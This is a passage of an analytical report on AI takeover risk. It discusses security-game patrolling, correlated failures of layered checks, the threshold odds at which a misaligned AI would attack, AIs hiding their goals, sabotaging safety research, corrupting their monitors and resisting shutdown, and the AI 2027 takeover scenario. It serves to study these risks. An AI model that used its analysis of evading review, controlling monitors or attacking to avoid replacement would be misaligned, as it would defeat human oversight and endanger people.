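| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Randomising with the best odds reduces the thief's gain by a quarter, which is the most any schedule for a single guard can achieve. The last row shows that badly chosen odds can be worse than no randomness, because a guard who tosses a coin loses more than one who never moves, despite being harder to predict.

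The thief can also succeed without predicting anything, because robbing the poorer building works three nights out of four. This is another counterexample to premise 2, the claim that a plan survives resistance only if its maker can predict the defenders well.

Prediction would still help the thief. A thief who knew where the guard was each night would gain 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the fourth, or 1.5 on average. Keeping the choice secret therefore reduces the guard's average loss by 0.75 a night. If the thief stole the schedule, the guard would do better to stand at the richer building every night.

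The guard doesn't have to predict the thief either. When one side's loss is the other's gain, the cap of 0.75 holds even if the thief has never studied the odds. Like a chess engine, the guard chooses the plan with the best guaranteed result. But the guard must know what the targets are worth, and the cap may offer little protection if guards are scarce. Three guards who share 100 equally valuable buildings leave each building unprotected 97% of the time.

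### Dogs and checkpoints

The police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, a routine that an observer could learn. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose which roads into the airport to check, and that November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that the police asked for randomised schedules. People are bad at inventing random sequences, so a schedule that an officer randomises by hand will probably contain patterns.

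ARMOR starts from estimates of how much damage an attack on each road or terminal would do and how likely a patrol would be to stop it. These estimates vary by type of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, and the police also estimate how common each type is. ARMOR then calculates the odds of choosing each patrol option that give the police the best average result, assuming that every attacker knows those odds and picks the best target. It uses the odds to draw a schedule at random. If the police can staff two of three checkpoints, and the third has little value, ARMOR might choose the two valuable ones 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Scheduling the dog patrols was a larger problem, with 784 possible police choices and eight terminals to attack, but the program could solve it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds.

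Officers can overrule the schedule, for instance if they have a tip about a particular road. ARMOR alerts them when an override conflicts strongly with the calculated odds, because frequent overrides would undo the benefit of the calculation.

In a computer comparison, three dog teams that ARMOR placed scored higher than six teams placed with equal odds at every terminal. This shows how much the weights can matter, but ARMOR chose its schedules to maximise the same score that the comparison used. If the police had misjudged what attackers wanted, the real benefit would have been smaller.

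Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly and that the police kept using the program for ten years. The absence of a major attack would prove little, because an airport that could expect one attack every 50 years would have about an 82% chance of a decade without one even if its patrols were useless.

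### Boats and trains

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began using a similar system, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compare the patrols before and after. The old patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable targets did not consistently get the most visits. With PROTECT, patrols no longer dropped off on one day, and the valuable targets got frequent visits all week. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a better deterrent. Crews also reported more illegal activity with no more boats than before. However, they had received better guidance on how to patrol, so PROTECT may not explain all of the increase.

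One user suspected a fault because PROTECT had scheduled no patrols at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. But a program that picks one of 24 starting hours at random each day will leave about two of them unused over 60 days, on average. Changing the schedule to make it look more random would have made it more predictable.

PROTECT also assumes that attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes make mistakes, whereas ARMOR assumed that they always choose the best target. In simulations, the new assumption made the patrols more robust when crews couldn't follow the schedule exactly. It makes sense for human attackers, but a superintelligence might be closer to the faultless attacker that ARMOR was built for.

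Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues describe the best field test, which targeted fare evasion, in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*. Over 21 days in the summer of 2013, pairs of officers patrolled a Los Angeles metro line using either game-theoretic schedules or schedules that gave every option equal odds, without knowing which kind they had. They caught an average of 15.52 people per half-hour with the game-theoretic schedules, compared with 9.55 with equal odds. The true advantage may be larger, because on eight of the ten days with equal odds, officers used their right to go somewhere they thought more promising.

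Both kinds of schedule were random, however, so the trial shows the value of choosing the odds well but doesn't test the value of randomness itself. Passengers also had too little time to learn the odds, and catching more people doesn't show that more were deterred.

Interruptions also disrupted the project's patrols. Officers stopped to write citations or help passengers, and missed their trains. In simulations of another line, schedules that ignored such delays let 11% of passengers evade fares when nothing went wrong. With just a 5% chance of an interruption, evasion rose to 44% or 74%, depending on what the officers did after being interrupted. Defenders therefore also need plans that can adapt, and Delle Fave and colleagues solved this problem by giving officers a phone app that supplied a new schedule from wherever they were.

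### Ten checks in a row

A takeover attempt might have to get past many checks, such as a developer's monitoring software, a bank's fraud department and a suspicious engineer. Suppose there are ten, and each catches 20% of attempts. If they work independently, the chance of passing all ten is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

Ten weak checks can therefore make a fairly strong barrier, whether or not such odds would discourage an AI from trying. But if all ten miss the same 80% of attempts, the chance of passing them all is 80%, the same as for a single check.

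Independence matters more than variety. If ten identical guards along a road each independently search one traveller in five at random, a smuggler has only an 11% chance of avoiding a search. Ten inspectors with different training and equipment would all miss the same smugglers if none of them were allowed to open a diplomatic bag. If 80% of smugglers used diplomatic bags, 80% would get through, and the rest would too once they learned about the rule.

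Real checks probably lie somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, all the checks share a weakness that accounts for half of the attempts any one check misses, and they are otherwise independent.

| How the checks fail | Chance of passing 10 checks | Chance of passing 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 1% |
| Half of each check's misses come from a common weakness | 41% | 40% |
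| All of each check's misses come from a common weakness | 80% | 80% |

Doubling the number of checks hardly helps in the middle row, because the weakness they share lets 40% of attempts through regardless. Defenders would gain more by finding and fixing that weakness.

Separate teams don't necessarily make independent mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, found that such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and expects AI systems built from the same model to share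 even more mistakes. It cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Even programs from different models tended to fail together, and a majority vote among five of them brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

The same problem may affect the methods developers use to keep AI systems aligned. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the easiest techniques to use are training an AI on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system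 supervise a stronger one. They think the same five conditions could defeat all three. One is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Their analysis is exploratory and rests on argument rather than experiments, but it gives a specific reason not to multiply the failure rates together.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming failures are independent at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A tester would typically need billions of trials to observe a one-in-10-billion failure even once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence for AI but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

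The 11% figure also applies only to a single attempt. An attacker that could try 20 times, with the same chance each time and no penalty for failure, would have about a 90% chance of getting through at least once.

### Improvised responses

People resisting an AI would do many different things, but they wouldn't choose them at random. A bank would protect its money, a general would follow military doctrine, and a power company would try to keep the lights on. An AI that understood these motives could predict much more than the odds of each action. Nobody would have matched the odds of defending each target to its value either, and the example of the guard who tossed a coin shows how much that can weaken a defence.

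The defender in a security game also makes one coordinated decision. If the two buildings had two guards who could talk to each other, they would take one building each and the thief would get nothing. If the guards couldn't talk and each had to choose at random, each would do best to pick the richer building about 63% of the time. They would sometimes both guard the same building, and the thief would gain 0.40 on average. Governments and companies that respond separately to an AI could likewise all protect the same thing. They need to coordinate who protects what without letting a single lie or software flaw defeat them all.

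Defenders who asked similar AI systems for advice in an emergency would be even less independent than people who follow the same news. A false report from a trusted source could mislead a hundred organisations that had nothing else in common.

ARMOR's list of targets is the hardest part of its method to copy. The airport had eight terminals, but nobody can list everything an AI might use to gain control. If the thief finds a third building, worth 2, that the guard doesn't know about, the thief can take 2 every time, whatever odds the guard sets for the other buildings.

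Improvisation has one advantage over a randomised schedule, because an AI that broke into the police computers could read tomorrow's patrols but couldn't steal a plan that nobody had made yet. An improvised response might surprise a poorly informed attacker more, but unlike a randomised schedule, it doesn't cap what a well-informed attacker could gain.

Defenders can arrange some randomisation in advance. Suppose a company's staff review a random 5% of the actions its AI agents take. A plan that needs 50 suspicious actions then has only about an 8% chance of avoiding review (0.95⁵⁰), while a plan that needs one has a 95% chance. This holds even if the AI knows the odds, provided it can't see or influence which actions the company selects. The figures also assume that reviewers recognise the suspicious actions they see. If the AI has found a disguise that works on them, it can use it for all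 50 actions.

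## A thousand simulated attackers and a model of war: would an uncertain AI attack?

Premise 4 is that a rational AI would not act on a plan it expected to fail. But whether poor odds would stop an AI depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Similarly, a patient may sensibly choose an operation that usually fails if the disease is certain to be fatal without it.

### The lowest odds an AI would accept

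Let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let V be the value it puts on each outcome. Attacking looks better than waiting if:

p × V(win) + (1 − p) × V(fail) > V(wait)

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the AI would attack:

threshold = (V(wait) − V(fail)) / (V(win) − V(fail))

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, because its developer would delete it after a failure. Waiting would be worth 60 if the AI stays in use, but 0 if its developer shuts it down or replaces it with a system that has different goals.

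| Chance that the developer shuts down or replaces the AI | Value of waiting | Lowest chance of success the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60% |
| 50% | 30 | 30% |
| 90% | 6 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.6% |

An AI that was certain it would be replaced would attack however small its chance of success. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes paying AI systems to cooperate, argues that misaligned AIs currently have "little to lose" by rebelling, since people would quickly modify them or shut them down if they pursued their goals openly.

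But failure can be worse than replacement. If a failed attempt would lead developers to find and remove the same goals from later models, the AI might value failure at −20. With a 90% chance of replacement, it would then need a 22% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, instead of 6%.

Waiting also preserves the option of attacking later. An AI with a 20% chance of winning today and an 80% chance in two years should wait if it is more than 25% likely to remain undetected until then. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be easy, and an AI's trade-offs become more complicated without it.

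Human unpredictability deters an AI if it pushes p, the AI's chance of success, below the threshold at which it would attack. Suppose doubts about how people would respond cut p from 50% to 20%. An AI with a threshold of 30% would call off its attack, but an AI with a threshold of 6% would still attack. Unpredictability can also lower the threshold, because an AI that can't tell whether its developer will keep it running next month has a reason to attack soon.

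Uncertainty about its chance of success doesn't alone deter an AI that cares only about its average result. If it thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0% or 40%, it will act as if the chance were 20%.

### AIs that would settle for less

Many people would rather have $40 than a coin toss for $100. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to have the same preference, and illustrates it with an AI that values w dollars at:

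u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

To this AI, $394 is worth 98% as much as the whole universe. Suppose it thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. The payment that makes it indifferent between the two options satisfies:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.5

This makes x about $394. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would demand more than half the universe, even if it was sure that people would hand it over.

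If the cautious AI thought people were 90% likely to pay, about $81 would be enough. But no sum would be enough if it thought its chance of winning was higher than the chance that people would keep their promise. So an AI that finds people erratic may doubt both that it can beat them and that they will pay.

Nobody can yet train precise preferences into an AI, but some evidence suggests that rough ones are possible. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four models to behave like it. These models had never seen the format of the test used to measure caution, but they did about as well on it as models trained directly on that format. Two of the four also handled unfamiliar kinds of decision better. It is much less certain how a capable, misaligned AI would act on a real opportunity.

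### The most optimistic AI attacks first

So far, this report has covered only a single AI deciding whether to attack. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) simulated a thousand AIs. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed.

In the simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs secretly prepare to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs to reach a good chance of victory, such as 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of the AIs are within two years of the truth. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years.

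An estimate that low is 3.1 standard deviations below the average, and any particular AI has only about a 0.1% chance of making one. With a thousand AIs, though, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them will. In general, if n AIs make independent estimates:

chance that nobody attacks before year t = (chance that one estimate is later than t)ⁿ

Half of all estimates are later than year 10, so the chance that nobody attacks too early is (1/2)ⁿ.

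| Number of AIs | Average time of the first attack | Chance that it comes at least 4 years early | Chance that nobody attacks too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 7% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With three AIs, an attack at least four years early is only about half as likely as one that comes on time. Although titotal overstates the chance by describing the two as equally likely, a few plotting AIs are still enough to make an early attack probable.

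titotal names people's unpredictable responses as one reason why the AIs' estimates would vary, and more variation makes the first attack earlier. With a thousand AIs and a standard deviation of 1 year, it comes after 6.8 years on average. With a standard deviation of 3 years, it comes almost immediately. So unpredictability brings an early attack when many AIs judge their chances separately and each acts on its own judgment.

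However, an early attack isn't necessarily weak, and the simulation doesn't include its chance of success. If an AI's chance of victory rose steadily from zero to 80% over the 10 years, an attack after 3.5 years would have a 28% chance. If the chance instead doubled every year until it reached 80%, the same attack would have less than a 1% chance. People could hope to learn from an attack that unlikely to succeed, but a 28% chance of defeat would be an enormous gamble.

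### Shared mistakes, alliances and caution

The result depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. Copies of one model may make mostly the same mistakes, and a few companies make most of the strongest models. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors were 0.9, the first of a thousand attacks would come after about 8 years on average instead of 3.5, and there would be about a 14% chance that none of them attacked too early. If all the AIs made the same mistake, they would behave like a single AI, with a 50% chance of waiting long enough. But if they were all too optimistic, they would attack at once, which would be harder to stop than a single attack.

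AIs that could communicate might also agree to wait, or restrain the reckless ones. titotal doubts this would work, because thousands of differently trained AIs would have trouble trusting each other and would have a lot to gain by betraying the alliance. People might also detect it. titotal also suggests that one attack could set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown. In the attack rule, that expectation lowers the value of waiting.

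A weak AI also has options besides attacking and waiting. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in 2028 that knows it has no realistic chance of taking over. It never tries to, but it quietly sabotages safety research when it can, and a more capable successor later takes over. Such sabotage produces no warning shot, but it helps the AI only if a successor wins and has similar goals or chooses to reward it. Redwood Research thinks two misaligned AIs may well have different goals, especially if developers deliberately change the training data between models.

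Extreme caution would also delay the first attack. Every AI would have to add about 6.5 years to its estimate for the first of a thousand attacks to come at the right time on average. But if developers had a 10% chance each year of detecting or replacing any given AI, it would have only about a 50% chance of lasting through those extra years. titotal accepts that some AIs might wait until they were 99.999% sure of winning, but sees no reason to expect all of them to.

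In a discussion of *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one participant expected some AIs to break out early whether or not it was rational. Another agreed that reckless attempts would probably happen, but thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally. If so, people could safely learn from most early attacks, but those attacks would come from AIs that looked too weak to worry about.

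### When progress is fast

The basic simulation has a thousand equally capable AIs that don't improve for a decade, which is unrealistic given how fast AI is improving. So titotal ran another version in which developers release new AIs over five years. Over that period, the preparation an AI needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of it falls from 3 years to 1. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. Early AIs were worse at judging their chances and had a head start.

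In a third version, the AIs are released over 50 years, and the preparation time they need falls from 100 years to 1. The competent AIs win, because an early AI that underestimates the time needed by 30 years still plans to wait 70 years, and a later model takes over before then. When titotal cut the initial preparation time to 70 years, the same mistake led to an attack after 40 years, and the first attack was again premature. So early AIs provide a warning only if their mistakes are large enough to make them attack before better AIs arrive.

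titotal concedes that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, but considers this extremely unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord is more worried. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks society could lose its warning shots if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. With cars and guns, people encountered weaker versions first.

### Would people learn from a failed attack?

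A warning shot protects people only if they respond to it well. titotal expects a strong response, with several failed AI attacks leading to strict regulation or a ban. titotal points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, changed airport security for decades, and that the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for just as long.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website. They think an AI clumsy enough to fail would have to be far less capable than a superintelligence, so people might draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Covid-19 could have led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but it didn't. By contrast, American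 officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the 11 September attacks as a reason to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps those who already have a plan. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such shocks now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that almost nobody is working on how to use them.

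*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, and it must happen early enough for people to act. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, turn against further AI development as a result, and have a suitable policy ready. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would have a 17% chance of meeting all eight.

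Physical damage isn't enough to make an attack vivid. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression on the public. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment, but people noticed it because it caused queues and panic buying. Even when people notice a cyberattack, they may respond by buying more AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. But it examines pandemics, military uses and human cyberattacks, and leaves rogue AI to future research. People could blame AI more easily for a takeover attempt than for a pandemic.

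Some people, including one commenter on *Risk-averse AIs*, think failed attempts would be so useful as evidence that developers shouldn't prevent them by making AIs cautious. One of the report's authors replied that an AI would probably need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a large risk to take with everyone's future. The most convincing evidence would also come from attempts that got far, and those are the most likely to succeed. A lesser attempt could look like a bug or one company's mistake, and people may disagree about whether the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more than that.

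### A bargain that neither side can find

The attack rule treats defenders as an obstacle, but they could also negotiate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a model of war to conflicts between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. The political scientist James Fearon set out the model in 1995 to explain why countries fight even though war destroys things they could have shared.

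In one of Goldstein's examples, two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the disputed resources. Each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both would prefer any division that gave each side more than 40%.

If the two sides disagree about the AI's chance of winning, there may be no division of the disputed resources that both prefer to war. Suppose the resources are worth 1 in total and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while people think it has only a 0.2 chance.

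- The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 from war, so it will accept no less than 0.5.
- People expect (1 − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so they will offer the AI no more than 0.3.

No bargain exists, even though war would waste 0.2. If people agreed that the AI had a 0.6 chance, they would offer up to 0.7, and any share between 0.5 and 0.7 would be better for both sides than fighting. In general, a bargain exists only if:

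AI's estimate of its chance − people's estimate of the AI's chance ≤ combined cost of war

Uncertainty makes a large gap between the two sides' estimates more likely. Suppose each side's estimate is right on average but has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI's estimate will then exceed people's by more than 0.2 about 8% of the time, or about 24% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.2. Human unpredictability therefore makes conflict more likely when it leads the two sides to different estimates, even if neither side is biased.

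Goldstein expects unusually large disagreements about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, AIs behave unexpectedly in new situations, and nobody has fought an AI before. This uncertainty wouldn't cause a war if both sides shared it, but they may analyse the evidence differently. People may also be overconfident. Anyone who thinks an AI can only ever be an obedient tool will put its chance of victory at zero, and in the example above would offer it at most 0.1.

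### Secret defences and broken promises

Suppose people are right that the AI's chance of winning is only 0.2, because they have built hidden defences. Because it doesn't know about them, the AI still estimates 0.6 and starts a war it will probably lose. If it suspected strong defences and lowered its estimate to 0.3, it would accept a share of 0.2, and people would offer up to 0.3. Hidden defences therefore deter an attacker only if it suspects they exist.

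People may still prefer to keep the secret. Suppose an AI that knew about the defences could work around some of them, raising its chance to 0.35. The two sides could settle on any share for the AI between 0.25 and 0.45. If they agreed on the midpoint, people would get 0.65, less than the 0.7 they expect from keeping the secret and fighting. Both sides also have a reason to bluff about their strength, and Goldstein thinks bluffing would be especially effective when so little is known about what AIs can do.

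War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of winning this year and everyone expects it to have a 0.7 chance next year. If people fight now, they have a 0.8 chance of keeping everything for both years, which is worth 1.6, minus the 0.1 they lose by fighting. If the AI instead offers to concede everything this year, people get 1 now, but next year the AI can insist on at least 0.6, leaving them at most 0.4. They expect 1.5 from fighting and at most 1.4 from peace, so they attack first unless the AI can make a binding promise not to use its new power. An AI that foresaw this might attack even earlier.

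An agreement can itself shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker from then on, and would have to trust people not to exploit that weakness. Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AIs improve, since countries can often resolve gradual changes in power by negotiating but find sudden ones much harder.

Unpredictability can also make a war more destructive. Goldstein describes a choice between total war and limited war, in which each side spares some targets. Each side's payoff is 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better with restraint only if it is more than 50% sure that its opponent will show restraint too. Human armies can rely on familiar limits, such as sparing civilians, because both sides have civilians to protect. An AI may have none, and its computers may be in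 the middle of human cities.

### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that a powerful AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. Goldstein partly agrees, because an AI vastly stronger than humanity would lose almost nothing by fighting. The model applies to a middle period in which both sides would lose a lot by fighting.

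Even then, an AI that was hiding its goals would have to reveal them to negotiate, and its developer could respond by retraining it. Redwood Research suggests that an independent foundation could hold payments for the AI, so that the AI wouldn't have to trust its developer. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says of the present arrangement: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

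The evidence that AIs respond to payment is weak. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, object to tasks it didn't want to do. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donations. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Anthropic's head of model welfare did.

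Trust is another obstacle, because developers routinely deceive AIs to test them. An AI that has learned this may treat a genuine offer as another test. Transformer reports a proposal for companies to mark real offers with an "honest" tag and never use the tag falsely.

Defenders therefore gain more from being unpredictable about some things than others. Random reviews deter an AI best if it knows how often they succeed, so a company could show it the results of past reviews. If the company were also unpredictable about keeping its promises, the AI would have less reason to accept a deal and more reason to attack.

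## The AI 2027 scenario and Vitalik Buterin's reply: attacks that leave no time to respond

Deterrence and bargaining matter only if the AI expects a fight. If it could win before anyone resisted, the defenders' unpredictability would make no difference, and premise 1, that a plan has to survive resistance, would be false. Several writers have tried to describe how one AI, or many, could become able to win this way.

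### A workforce of copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

His numbers depend on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and imagined an AI, built in about 2036, that could do any job a person can do remotely. Training it would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run the AI for:

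10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

That is 317 million copies each working for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central figure, and using Cotra's figure would give 32 million copies instead. One commenter asked what would happen if a developer had already spent 99% of its budget on training. The remaining 1% would pay for about 3.2 million copies, still more than the number of people in the American armed forces. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had paid for such a speculative project would probably raise the same amount again once it had worked.

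A workforce like this would be better at acting than at predicting people. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 317 million forecasts from them may be little better than one. But the copies could watch a great many people at once and respond quickly to what those people did.

The AIs' weakness is that people could switch off the data centres they run in. Karnofsky expects AIs to look for a safe "headquarters", perhaps on property that human allies buy for them, and to behave well until they have one. He compares this to a revolution, in which most rebels avoid doomed, isolated attacks and wait for a chance to rise together. One reader replied that people would also start fighting once they saw the danger, and would have more reason to unite than the two sides in a civil war. Another doubted that the AIs would unite, because even a small difference in goals might end their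 cooperation. Karnofsky thought the answer was unclear, but that similar training could easily give AIs similar goals.

### From a clever AI to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident, arguing in *We'd Lose*, a chapter of their 2025 book, that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. It could then hack the systems that run essential infrastructure, and eventually control robots of its own. As evidence that an AI could raise money, they cite a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. However, its donors gave openly, and nobody was trying to stop them.

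They also think an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" would beat us. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood, and it could think faster and never rest. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that rate, it could do 14 months of thinking during a one-hour emergency meeting and 27 years' worth in a day.

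An AI that thinks quickly may still be slow to act, because factories, deliveries and experiments take time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would need physical experiments, but doubt that these would delay a superintelligence much. They expect much of its power to come from new technology, which people today can foresee about as well as a scientist in 1850 could foresee the inventions of the next hundred years. If so, the defenders would have the worse prediction problem, because even a perfect defense against the attacks they knew about could miss one they hadn't imagined.

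Like the Stockfish argument, the chapter relies on the principle that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. *Book Review*, a mostly favourable assessment, accepts this but would add "probably" to the claim that everyone would die. The principle is sound when nearly every route leads to the same outcome, and finding out whether that is true of a takeover requires examining some routes.

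### How the AI wins in AI 2027

The best-known takeover scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues. They admit they are guessing at the strategy of something smarter than themselves, but they wanted to be specific enough for critics to say where the story goes wrong. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending the AI takes over.

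By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind.

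Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still be able to "pull the plug", so it makes itself useful instead. It gives politicians and military leaders excellent advice, trades favours, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments let their AIs run new industrial zones, which soon produce a million robots a month. The next year the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a single new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. They say it will serve all of humanity, but they design it to serve themselves. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when people are in the way of its expansion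 and can no longer resist. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

In AI 2027, the takeover is complete long before the killing starts. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack in 2030 drives an already disempowered humanity to extinction.

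The AI in this story, Agent-5, predicts people well enough to know what evidence would alarm the committee, and it makes sure that such evidence never appears. But it is predicting only a few people, whose messages it can read, and it has frequent chances to correct itself, so its plan is adaptive. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

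Human unpredictability matters most at the committee's vote. If each of the ten members independently had a 60% chance of voting to continue, the committee would have a 63% chance of a majority for continuing, a 20% chance of a tie and a 17% chance of a majority for stopping. In the scenario's other ending, the company slows down and people remain in control. So a few people whom Agent-4 couldn't fully control had a good chance of defeating it in 2027, but by 2030 even billions of people had almost no chance.

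### Ways to avoid predicting people

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, and *AI 2027* describe five main ways for an attacker to manage without detailed forecasts of its opponents.

| Method | What the attacker no longer has to predict | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | How people would react if they knew | Somebody notices, or an accomplice talks |
| Speed | What people would do after the first few hours or days | Physical work takes longer than thinking |
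| Control of the defenders' tools | Which defence people would choose | People keep some tools that the attacker can't reach |
| Several routes at once | Which route people would block | Each route adds a risk of discovery |
| Accepting power that people hand over | How people would react to a seizure of power | People change their minds while they can still take it back |

Secrets are harder to keep the longer they have to last. Agent-5 and its successor hide their intentions for about 30 months between December 2027 and the attack. A 1% chance of exposure each month would give them a 74% chance of reaching the attack undetected, and a 5% chance each month would give them a 21% chance. Exposure would matter less towards the end, though, because by then people couldn't do much about it.

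Control of the defenders' tools is the most powerful of the five, because it works even against responses the attacker never thought of. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but two of them are obsolete, another is Agent-5's accomplice, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. A suspicious engineer might investigate in many ways, but nearly all would require information from one of these systems.

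Using several routes at once helps only up to a point. Suppose each route has an independent 30% chance of success, and preparing each one carries a 10% chance of a discovery that ends the whole attempt. With n routes, the attacker's chance of winning is:

0.9ⁿ × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

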